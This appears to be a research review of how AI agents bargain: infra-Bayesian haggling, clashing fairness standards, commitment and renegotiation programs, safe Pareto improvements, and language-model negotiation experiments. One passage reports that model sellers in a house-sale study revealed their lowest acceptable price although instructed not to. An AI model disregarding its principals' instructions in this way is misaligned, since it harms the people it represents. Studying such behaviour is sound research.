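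Suppose both agents have given up on getting more than 2. Agent 1 follows the hypothesis that the password is defect–cooperate–defect, and agent 2 has a different password with five actions:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | defects | |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | agent 1 completes its password |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | agent 1's hypothesis fails |
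| 5 | cooperates | defects | both complete a password |
| 6 | cooperates | cooperates | both hypotheses hold |

After round 4, agent 1 switches to the hypothesis that the password is cooperate–cooperate. It has just cooperated once, so it completes this password in round 5, when agent 2 also completes its own. Both cooperate from round 6 on, because nothing refutes either hypothesis any more.

The passwords themselves do nothing, and neither agent knows the other's. The agents cooperate because they happen to finish at the same time. The hypotheses need to allow any behaviour beforehand so that the agents can try many of them.

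According to the post, this should work in games with a single efficient outcome, such as the stag hunt. The conjecture is that the agents will almost certainly reach that outcome as their lists grow, provided that enough of each agent's prior goes to passwords and the passwords vary enough in length. Suppose hypotheses have up to 20 states, each takes about 20 rounds to fail, and one in ten that an agent draws is a password. Each agent then tries a new password about every 200 rounds. If the timing is close to random, two agents have about a one in 200 chance of finishing in the same round on each attempt, so they need about 200 attempts, or 40,000 rounds. With two actions, there are about a million passwords of the permitted length, so the agents seem unlikely to run out first.

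This reasoning treats the timing as random, but each agent's choice of hypothesis depends on what happened before. One disappointment can also refute several passwords. In the example, round 4 refutes the password cooperate–defect as well, because agent 1 took those actions in rounds 2 and 3. The post acknowledges that agents will use up some passwords by accident, and suggests adding looser ones that tolerate small deviations.

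### Three ways down in the prisoner's dilemma

A password can also lead to a repeating cycle of actions. For example, an agent might expect that after the password it can defect against a cooperating partner in nine rounds out of ten, and that both will cooperate in the tenth. This hypothesis is worth 2.9. Cycles like these fill the gaps between 3 and 1, so the agents' demands can fall gradually.

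The agents have a chance to settle once their demands are compatible, meaning that some mix of outcomes would give each of them at least what it demands. Suppose both demands start at 3 and fall steadily, and the agents settle as soon as they can. The result then depends on how much faster one demand falls than the other:

| Speed of agent 1's descent relative to agent 2's | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | How often agent 2 exploits agent 1 |
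|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 2 | 2 | never |
| 1.5 times | 1.71 | 2.14 | one round in 7 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 2.25 | one round in 4 |
| 4 times | 1 | 2.5 | every second round |

In all other rounds, both cooperate. This calculation is much simpler than real haggling would be, but it shows why the post predicts three different results. Agents with similar priors reach mutual cooperation. If agent 1 has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, it accepts some exploitation, but both still do better than under mutual defection.

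If agent 1 has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than agent 2, its demand falls to 1 while agent 2 still wants more than 2.5. Agent 1 might then find a hypothesis under which it gets 1 by being exploited every second round, and agent 2 might come down to 2.5 in time to match it. Mutual defection is more probable, according to the post. The hypothesis that the other agent may do anything is also worth 1, and agent 1 is likely to draw it soon because it is very simple. Agent 1 then defects forever, and all of agent 2's more ambitious hypotheses eventually fail.

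In a single negotiation, an agent that concedes too fast leaves more for the other side. Here a small difference in how fast the agents concede has the same effect, but a large one probably leaves both agents with 1. A company that gave its agent a longer list of ambitious hypotheses could gain, but only if the other company's agent didn't concede much faster.

These paths are informal sketches. Compatible demands are not enough either, because the agents must also be at the same point in the cycle. If agent 2 plans to exploit agent 1 in every fourth round, agent 1's hypothesis has to allow a defection in exactly those rounds.

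### Where two agents can end up

Two haggling agents must settle into a repeating pattern, since each has a finite list of hypotheses and eventually stops switching between them. The post calls this pattern a *stable cycle* and conjectures that in any two-player game, either the result is close to Pareto-efficient, or one agent gets only what it can guarantee itself and the other plays its best response.

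In the prisoner's dilemma, the second form is mutual defection. In other games it can be harmless. For example, two friends want to meet at a pub. Each has a different favourite, but both would rather be together at the other's favourite than alone at their own. If one friend goes to the same pub every evening whatever the other does, the other does best to go there too. The outcome is efficient, although it may favour one of them. If neither friend gets stuck on one pub, they will probably divide their evenings between the two, according to the post.

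Trying simple hypotheses first could also help agents settle on a simple, obvious outcome, even if they have never communicated. Such outcomes are called *Schelling points*. For example, if three people can win a prize by all writing the letters A, B and C in the same order, most will write ABC. This advantage may be smaller if the agents' priors differ on what is simple.

### Three or more agents

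With more than two agents, some can settle among themselves while the rest are still haggling. A group can form a *coalition* once its members can guarantee that their current demands are met whatever the outsiders do. The members then repeat the same pattern of actions forever, and the others have to adapt to it. Further coalitions may form among the remaining agents.

The post gives an example with three players, Alice, Bob and Charlie, who can each ask for 1, 2 or 3:

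| Alice, Bob and Charlie ask for | They get |
|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 1 | 3, 3 and 1 |
| 1, 1 and 3 | 1, 1 and 3 |
| 2, 2 and anything | 2, 2 and 0 |
| any other combination | 0, 0 and 0 |

Alice, Bob and Charlie all start by asking for 3 and get nothing. If they lower their demands at similar rates, Alice and Bob soon both ask for 2. They get it whatever Charlie does, so nothing refutes their hypotheses and they stop lowering their demands, while Charlie gets 0. If Alice and Bob had each asked for 3 and Charlie for 1, each would have received 1 more.

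They could have reached this better outcome if Charlie had come down to 1 while Alice and Bob were still asking for 3. Charlie's slowness therefore hurts everyone, including Charlie. Once Alice and Bob have settled for 2, their demands can't rise again, so the inefficient outcome is permanent. The same persistence lets two agents keep cooperating.

In another example, each of three players names a partner. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get 1/3. Haggling agents start by demanding 5/12 and keep trying until two of them succeed. The result is Pareto efficient, since any other outcome would hurt at least one of the pair. But if each player has a two-thirds chance of being in the pair, their expected payoff is 2/3 × 5/12, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 they would each get if nobody paired up.

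A coalition may also be able to guarantee itself less if outsiders can predict its actions. Suppose two allies jointly choose left or right each round, and both win 1 if an outsider guesses wrong. If they choose at random, they can guarantee an average of 0.5. But haggling agents follow fixed cycles, and an outsider that learned the cycle could guess right every time. The post therefore credits a coalition only with what it could guarantee against outsiders whose actions are coordinated with its own. It suggests that more sophisticated agents might use cryptography to keep their choices unpredictable.

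In a review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy calls the resulting outcomes *haggling equilibria*. The agents are divided into coalitions, each of which can guarantee its members' payoffs given what the earlier coalitions are doing. No group within a coalition could have guaranteed all its members more, or it would have settled earlier, at higher demands. Alice and Bob's outcome is inefficient but still meets these conditions, because they can't get 3 each without Charlie's help. According to Kosoy, two-player games always have at least one efficient haggling equilibrium, but it is unknown whether this holds with more players. Even when an efficient equilibrium exists, the agents may not reach it.

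### Haggling and aspiration learning

Kosoy notes in a review that aspiration-based algorithms, such as Crandall and Goodrich's, use ideas somewhat similar to haggling. Both kinds of agent start with high expectations, keep doing what meets those expectations, and search again when they aren't met. But an aspiration-based agent adjusts its aspiration according to the payoffs it receives, while a haggling agent changes its demand only when its hypotheses fail.

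Good payoffs can't raise a haggling agent's demand, which should protect it from the "pumping" that worked against the S-algorithm. Hypotheses with several states also let the agent settle into cycles, such as one in which it is exploited every fourth round, whereas a satisfied S-algorithm agent repeats one action.

Haggling makes the search much slower. It takes about 40,000 rounds in the rough calculation for passwords, compared with about eight for two S-algorithm agents with suitable aspirations. A haggling agent also can't recover if its aspiration falls too far, because it lacks the random shifts in the model of Karandikar and colleagues.

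Random errors would be a serious problem for the simple version of the algorithm. If one of two cooperating agents defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, their cooperation has a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Each mistake permanently refutes the other agent's current hypothesis, unless that hypothesis allows for it. As mistakes accumulate, the agents can run out of passwords and end up defecting. The post describes a hoped-for extension to hypotheses that include probabilities, which agents would need statistical evidence to reject.

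Another idea is to keep adding longer passwords over time. Agents that were already cooperating would then occasionally deviate to try for more. This could break up the cooperation, but they would hopefully settle again by the same process. Agents that meet a new partner every round would need a different approach.

### From sketch to theorem

The post labels two of its claims conjectures, but Kosoy writes in a review that there is not yet even a rigorous conjecture that the algorithm converges to haggling equilibria. Phrases such as "varying enough" and "close to a Pareto-optimal outcome" would need exact definitions before anyone could prove or refute the claims. Kosoy guided the work and considers it potentially important, but describes the argument as quite informal.

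The reasoning also depends on a learning algorithm that always follows the most optimistic hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. Kosoy sees two ways to strengthen the argument. Researchers could make haggling equilibrium an explicit goal and look for efficient algorithms that reach it. Or they could show that any agent meeting reasonable standards for single-agent learning will reach one with other such agents. The second result would be much stronger, because companies could then build their agents without agreeing on an algorithm.

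Published progress in 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned single agents. *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* announced a 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy that extends a very general theory of how fast an agent can learn to cover hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, offered to supervise new researchers but cancelled that year's programme for lack of funding. The example projects did not include haggling, though the list wasn't exhaustive.

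Kosoy and Pathak studied computing time, which matters for haggling because the number of possible passwords doubles with each added action. In their setting, a learner repeatedly chooses an option, and each hypothesis restricts the average result of each option without fixing it. For one class of such problems, they found an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. Its total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. But several small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist for them. In one example, learning remains hard even though an agent that already knew the true hypothesis could easily find the best option.

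Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems without changing states, so it can't represent a password, which requires tracking how much of the sequence has been entered. Their experiments show how pessimism can help and hurt. In one, the option that gave a reward more often could also be a trap with a small chance of losing 1,000. When nearly all worlds contained the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that wrongly put the chance of a trap at 1%. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's typical total shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. A haggling agent that has fallen back on the hypothesis that its partner may do anything would lose out in a similar way if the partner was still willing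 to cooperate.

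## Why might capable agents still end in conflict?

Bargaining agents can miss a deal because they know too little about each other. They can also miss one when they know each other's payoffs exactly and their developers trained them to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues showed this in 2021 with agents that had learned different standards of fairness.

### Punishing the other side's idea of fairness

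In these experiments, a standard of fairness is a *welfare function*, a formula that scores an outcome from both agents' payoffs. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, and an inequity-averse function also subtracts a penalty for inequality. In the contract template game, the utilitarian function scores template A (payoffs of 4 and 1) higher, while the inequity-averse function scores template B (2 each) higher if its penalty is large enough. All impartial standards still exclude some outcomes, such as payoffs of 1 and 11 when payoffs of 15 and 10 are available.

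One of the two learning algorithms, a version of *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), learns two ways to play. The first maximises a welfare function if the other agent cooperates. The second minimises the other agent's reward, and amTFT switches to it when it detects a defection. The other algorithm, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function, but accounts for how its behaviour will change what the opponent learns.

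Agents from separate training runs typically still cooperated in games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but often failed to in the repeated template game. Pairs of LOLA agents settled on one template or the other during training, and agents from different pairs then failed to match. Agents that used amTFT with different welfare functions also kept choosing different templates. They did not punish each other, but they had no way of responding to the mismatch.

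In a coin-collecting game, differing standards can lead to punishment. Two agents, red and blue, move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. They can take the first coin only together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the agent of the matching colour can take the second coin. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total payoff, but under the inequity-averse standard, the agent that gains less from it may sometimes take its own coin instead. An amTFT agent with a different standard can mistake this for defection and punish it.

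The scores below run from 0, when cooperation fails, to 1, when the outcome is the best possible under one of the two standards:

| Standards the first agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A mismatch was very harmful with one assignment of roles (0.12) and almost harmless with the other (0.92). This is most likely because only the agent that gains less from the shared coin has anything to claim under the inequity-averse standard. If that agent is the utilitarian one, it makes no claim, so its partner has nothing to punish.

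### The price of accepting several standards

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed an agent that accepts both standards. It starts with one and, if its opponent turns out to follow the other, picks again at random. It punishes only real defection. With at least one such agent in the pair, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95.

However, an agent that accepts both standards ends up following whichever one an inflexible opponent insists on. In the template game, the average payoffs per round, once the agents have settled, would be:

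| | Company 2's agent accepts both | Company 2's agent accepts only the equal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1's agent accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Company 1's agent accepts only the larger total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible otherwise. So choosing which standards to accept is also a bargaining problem.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose company 1 could get more than 2 a round by sticking to template A's standard against an agent that follows template B's. Company 1 would then gain by abandoning any agreement on B, so no agreement on B would be stable. By the same reasoning, an agreement on A is stable only if company 2 can get at most 1 by sticking to B's standard against an agent that follows A's. An agent that gives its opponents more than these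 amounts when standards clash gives them a reason to exploit it.

The agents of 2021 were small neural networks, each trained for a single game. Newer tests use language models, which seem to follow a standard less strictly. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents aligned with different ethical frameworks negotiated an allocation. They influenced the result without overriding each other, and an agent aligned with one framework did not consistently maximise that framework's measure. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained over road space in 135 trials. Fairness-oriented objectives seemed to make agreement easier, but when only one side had them, the effect depended on that side's role, as in the coin game. Some negotiations ended in deadlock.

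Models can also share a standard of fairness by default, which prevents quarrels over what is fair but can waste part of the surplus. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes negotiations in which both sides asked for equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. About half of those rounds had a suboptimal result, in a setting where unequal allocations could be better for both sides.

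### Why commit before learning the other's demand?

More capable agents might be able to read each other's standards and make binding promises. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that even such agents could end up with incompatible demands.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who contest a resource. Before they bargain, each commits to a *program*, a procedure that takes in information about the other's program and produces a demand. Every commitment is fully credible and neither side has private information, so the causes of war that Fearon identified don't apply.

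The most obvious way for Bob to avoid a clash is to look at Alice's program before he chooses his own. DiGiovanni's argument against relying on this has four steps:

1. Alice's program can respond to whether Bob looked.
2. If Bob looked, he probably did so in order to fit his demand to hers.
3. Alice therefore gains by asking for more if Bob looked.
4. Bob can foresee this, so he may prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict.

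Suppose they are dividing $10,000 and Alice's program asks for $8,000 if Bob looks, so looking gets him $2,000 for certain. If he instead commits blindly to $5,000, he gets it if Alice's demand is compatible and nothing otherwise. Committing blindly is better on average if he puts the chance of compatibility above 40%, or above 70% if a clash would also cost him $5,000. At 75%, he would commit blindly in either case, with a one-in-four risk of conflict. DiGiovanni claims only that such clashes can happen between sensible agents. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an earlier post, gives the same reason for not waiting, namely that an agent can no longer influence the other's demand after learning it.

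Bob could also choose blindly but pick a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. That gives Alice a reason to write a program that demands more from such programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each could add an exception for incompatible demands, but might leave it out for fear that the other would exploit it. If news of a commitment takes time to arrive, both can lock in 60% before either learns of the other's commitment. Napel's slow adapters similarly gained from an opponent's flexibility, although they did not look ahead.

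The third route doesn't require either agent to see the other's program. If Alice and Bob make decisions in the same way, each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. Two copies of one program could both ask for half for this reason. DiGiovanni objects that agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence they consider important, and what shortcuts they take. This objection seems right for agents from rival companies but much weaker for copies of one model.

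### Secrecy, floors and repetition

The argument depends on Alice being able to tell that Bob looked. If he can look in secret, he avoids the clash without any penalty. DiGiovanni notes that Alice's program doesn't have to detect the look itself, because Alice could monitor Bob and lock in a high demand once he has looked.

Bob can also commit to part of his program first. If he rules out anything below $4,000 before looking at Alice's program, she gains nothing by asking for more than $6,000. DiGiovanni's model allows such partial commitments. If both sides set modest floors, they can compare programs afterwards and still reach a deal. But each side sets its floor without seeing the other's program, so the floors could still add up to more than $10,000, making a deal impossible.

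An agent that gradually lowers its demand until a deal is possible is still adapting to incompatibility. If Alice can predict how Bob will concede, she can wait for him to reach his lowest demand. She has no such reason to wait if Bob concedes only when she does, much as MiCRO does in the negotiating competitions, but she does have a reason to open higher. If they are dividing $10,000 and she demands all of it while Bob opens at $8,000, conceding in equal steps leaves her with $6,000 and him with $4,000. Neither can demand more than the full amount, though, and if both open there, each gets $5,000. Matching concessions therefore removes much of the danger of conflict, provided the agents can exchange many offers before anything becomes final.

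DiGiovanni's model also leaves out reputation. Repeated bargaining can strengthen the incentive to hold out, even though a single misjudgement is no longer a disaster. Suppose Alice and Bob divide $10,000 every month for two years, and Alice keeps asking for $8,000. If Bob refuses, he loses $2,000 that month but can try again the next. If his refusals eventually bring her down to $5,000, he gets $3,000 more in every remaining month, which would make up for as many as 14 months without a deal.

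### Will experienced agents reach an equilibrium?

Game theorists usually predict that rational agents will play a Nash equilibrium, which rules out a conflict in which either agent would have done better by yielding. DiGiovanni thinks this is too much to expect of agents with so many possible programs to choose from, because each would need accurate beliefs about the other's program. An agent may do better by committing before it has those beliefs.

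DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how a clash can follow from beliefs that make sense on each side. Two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

| Both choose | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| different slots | 0 | 0 |

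Each assistant thinks the other probably runs a program that asks for its own favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never will. The best reply to such a program is never to give way. Insisting is worth 3 if the other gives way, while giving way is worth 1, so insisting is better if the chance that the other gives way is above one third. If both assistants reason like this, neither principal gets a meeting.

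Experience should correct such beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, provided their priors don't rule out what the others do. DiGiovanni replies that Bob's past choices may be a poor guide to a new encounter with much higher stakes, particularly since he has revised the beliefs he based them on.

DiGiovanni expects rational agents to fall into several clusters and to be able to predict each other accurately only within a cluster. This would weaken another defence of equilibrium, which is that rational agents can predict each other by asking what they would do themselves. He adds that people often depart from equilibrium even in simple games.

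These replies are most convincing for unprecedented encounters. Purchasing agents that make thousands of similar deals have plenty of relevant data, and companies will probably replace agents that keep losing deals. We can reasonably expect these agents to reach some equilibrium, though not necessarily an efficient one.

### Making the conflict cheaper

Agents that cannot rule out conflict may still be able to agree beforehand on a less destructive form of it. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For example, two states that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as a war would.

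The difficulty is that a cheaper conflict can encourage tougher demands. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by changing all the payoffs together. Their example is a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose whether to dare or to swerve:

| | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
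| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 for the one that dares, 1 for the other | 5 for the one that dares, 3 for the other |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

In the original game, a player should dare if the other is more than 83% likely to swerve. If the players changed only the crash payoff, from −9 to −2, this threshold would fall to 60%, so they might crash more often. The replacement game instead halves every payoff and adds 2.5, which keeps the threshold at 83%. The players therefore have no new reason to dare, and no outcome is worse for either of them than before.

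The extra value comes from an option that player 2 would normally never use. In the original game, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for player 2, but the players can commit to using this option and sharing the 8. If player 1 dares and player 2 swerves in the replacement game, player 2 concedes in the original game and player 1 gives 3 of the 8 to player 2, keeping 5.

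Many bargaining problems have no unused value to draw on. When two agents divide a fixed $10,000, every full division uses all of it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party can help in nearly any game whose total payoff isn't constant. The players sell this party a contract whose value depends on how they play.

The method assumes that agents will play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way, as *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. Anyone who accepts this assumption can prefer one game to another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) develops this idea more generally. A marketplace could choose the game for the agents it hosts.

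### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues take a different approach, for programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary bargaining strategy and works as follows:

1. If the other program does not renegotiate, follow the ordinary strategy.
2. If it does, work out what the two ordinary strategies would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
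4. Otherwise, keep the original outcome.

Two assistants that each insist on their own slot could move to slot 3 in this way and each get 1 instead of 0. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents disagree about what values to give a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If they use renegotiation programs, they still make these demands and fight if the demands clash, but they don't use the device.

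Alice could exploit a program that lowered its demand after a clash. She can't exploit one that renegotiates in this way, because the fallback is available to her only if she makes the same demand she would have made against Bob's ordinary strategy.

Agents might still choose tougher ordinary strategies because they expect a fallback. Suppose the first assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the second will give way. Without renegotiation, insisting is worth 0.6 on average and yielding is worth 1, so it yields and the second principal gets 3. With slot 3 as the fallback, insisting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the first assistant insists. If the second assistant insists too, its principal gets 1 instead of 3.

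The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that might prevent this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not taken part. The first assistant meets this condition because it commits to insisting before it knows whether the other will renegotiate. *Foreknowledge independence* requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. The first assistant fails this condition because it would have yielded if it had known that. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

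The agents also have to agree on which improvement to use, which could restart the bargaining. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes and choose from the overlap. They proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent expects to lose nothing by accepting fallbacks that give both sides at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. This guarantee is most valuable when conflict is worse than giving in, as in the template game, where it secures the companies payoffs of 2 and 1 instead of 0 each. It doesn't help two agents dividing a $10,000 discount, because a split that gives one of them everything is also efficient, so the guaranteed payoff is zero.

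The proof assumes that the agents commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's programs would respond to programs other than their own. Each must also be confident that others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to relax or test these assumptions. It also thinks the algorithm behind the guarantee needs reworking, because the algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder.

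Early decisions could also rule out such agreements, since an agent that has already made an unconditional commitment may be unable to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend unconditional commitments. In its experience so far, the models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material.

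## How do language models concede to one another?

Most of the agents described so far lower their demands by a written rule, but a language model has no such rule unless its prompt supplies one. Researchers can read its offers, and sometimes the reasoning it writes before making them, but they have to infer its aspiration level. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, models from different companies ended up with quite different shares. Other experiments examine how models change their offers during a negotiation and what causes those changes.

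### The shape of the descent

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) with people who had negotiated over the same house in an earlier study. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so a price of $230,000 split the $10,000 surplus equally. Each model bargained with a copy of itself 100 times. Much stronger models have since overtaken all four.

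Shah and colleagues wanted a curve that, unlike the time-dependent tactics of the 1990s, could start slowly, speed up and slow down again, so they fitted each side's offers to

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, so the offers move from about d − b to about d + b. The parameter a sets how fast they move, and c sets when the move happens. For a buyer whose offers rise from $226,000 to $232,000, d is $229,000 and b is $3,000.

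*Burstiness* is the pace a multiplied by the span b, after each has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations. It is high when a negotiator makes a large concession suddenly. The *Concession-Rigidity Index* (CRI) is

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T),

where T is the number of rounds. The steep middle part of the curve lasts 1.32/|a| rounds and contains about 58% of the total movement, and the index is the share of the negotiation that falls outside it. With a = 1 and six rounds, the steep part lasts 1.32 rounds and the index is 0.78. With a = 0.25, it lasts 5.3 rounds and the index is 0.12. A high value means that the negotiator holds still, concedes in a burst and holds still again. A low value means an almost even pace. (The paper also describes the index as the share of turns without a concession, but the formula doesn't measure that.)

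| | Buyer's burstiness | Buyer's CRI | Seller's burstiness | Seller's CRI | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

The models timed their concessions much as people did when selling, but moved in smaller and more even steps when buying. The timing doesn't explain the prices, however. The GPT-4.1-mini buyer typically got the house for $225,000 and so kept the whole surplus. Its offers probably changed evenly because they hardly changed at all, although Shah and colleagues take its very low index as a sign of over-compliance.

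The model sellers gave the surplus to the buyers. When selling, three of the four models often revealed the lowest price they would accept, although they were instructed not to. Model buyers' offers centred on $225,000, compared with about $230,000 for offers from human buyers and sellers. Prices were almost the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive talk by the buyers can't explain the sellers' concessions.

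Both measures are rough. A typical negotiation lasted five or six rounds, and a curve with four adjustable parameters can closely fit that few offers however the negotiator behaved. Burstiness also depends on the other negotiations in the dataset, so its values mean little outside this study.

Shah and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to make one side stronger or weaker. A weak buyer, for example, had young children, a flat that was too small and no other house in mind. Prices barely reflected these changes. When the prompts included a full description of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five, including the one with a strong buyer. With o4-mini, a seller desperate to sell in a recession got $235,000, while a seller in no hurry got only $226,300.

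### The pull of the first price

A house sale like this has only one term to negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, car model, delivery date and warranty. Random weights determined how much each term mattered to each side. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. The main experiment ran 100 negotiations per condition with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

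Such a summary should be valuable. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a sedan, and who doesn't mind which model it sells, can agree to the sedan in return for a higher price. The models did take in the information. Halfway through the talks, over 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's main priorities was correct. But the information did little for the agent that had it:

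| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Payoffs run from 0 for the worst feasible contract to 1 for the best. Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's payoff and, if anything, lowered the seller's. Cosentino and colleagues found the same when they repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

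To find out why, the researchers checked whether each revised offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted, and whether it also moved towards the agent's own top priorities. Revisions meant to suit the other side typically gained the agent nothing or left it worse off. When buyer and seller wanted different car models or interiors, the buyer usually got its way. Sellers that gave in on these points didn't get a noticeably higher price in return.

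The final price depended mostly on the first price anyone proposed. Across 123 sedan deals, the final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price, though the paper shows this in a chart and gives no correlation. Price made up only about 17% of the buyer's payoff, so the first offer largely fixed the price but not the whole contract.

A sale in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office market in which Claude models bargained for the company's employees, shows how an opening price can affect the final price. One agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, the other offered $55, and they settled halfway, at $65. If both sides expect to split the difference, a seller that asks for $10 more gets $5 more, provided the buyer's first offer stays the same.

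Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both agents to write down a trade before every offer. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both proposals were sensible, but the second undid the first. Among informed agents, the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals became no more efficient.

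### When agents know each other's exact values

An agent that knows only how the other side ranks its priorities can't tell how much the other side would give up. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) therefore compared giving agents this kind of partial information with giving them the other side's exact values. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, mostly against copies of themselves, and told every agent to maximise its own gain.

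In one setting, two agents exchanged units of two goods, in 90 markets per model and condition. In another, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price, and a buyer and seller traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The table gives the share of the largest possible surplus that the agents realised:

| Setting | Model | Partial information | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
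| Exchange | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Exchange | GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Exchange | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Exchange | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Knowing each other's exact values helps agents find beneficial exchanges, but it also lets an agent work out how much it can take. Suppose agent A has good X and agent B has good Y. A values each unit of X at 1 and each unit of Y at 2, while B values them at 5 and 1. If they swap two units of each, A gains 2 and B gains 8. If A knows B's values, it may instead offer one unit of X for two of Y, so that both gain 3. B still does better than with no deal, but their total gain falls from 10 to 6.

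With full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 made more counter-offers that raised their own gain but lowered the total. Claude Sonnet 5 found good exchanges that it had often missed when it knew less, and both sides gained from them. Good exchanges are harder to find with ten goods than with two, and in the ten-good case full disclosure raised the surplus for nine of the ten models.

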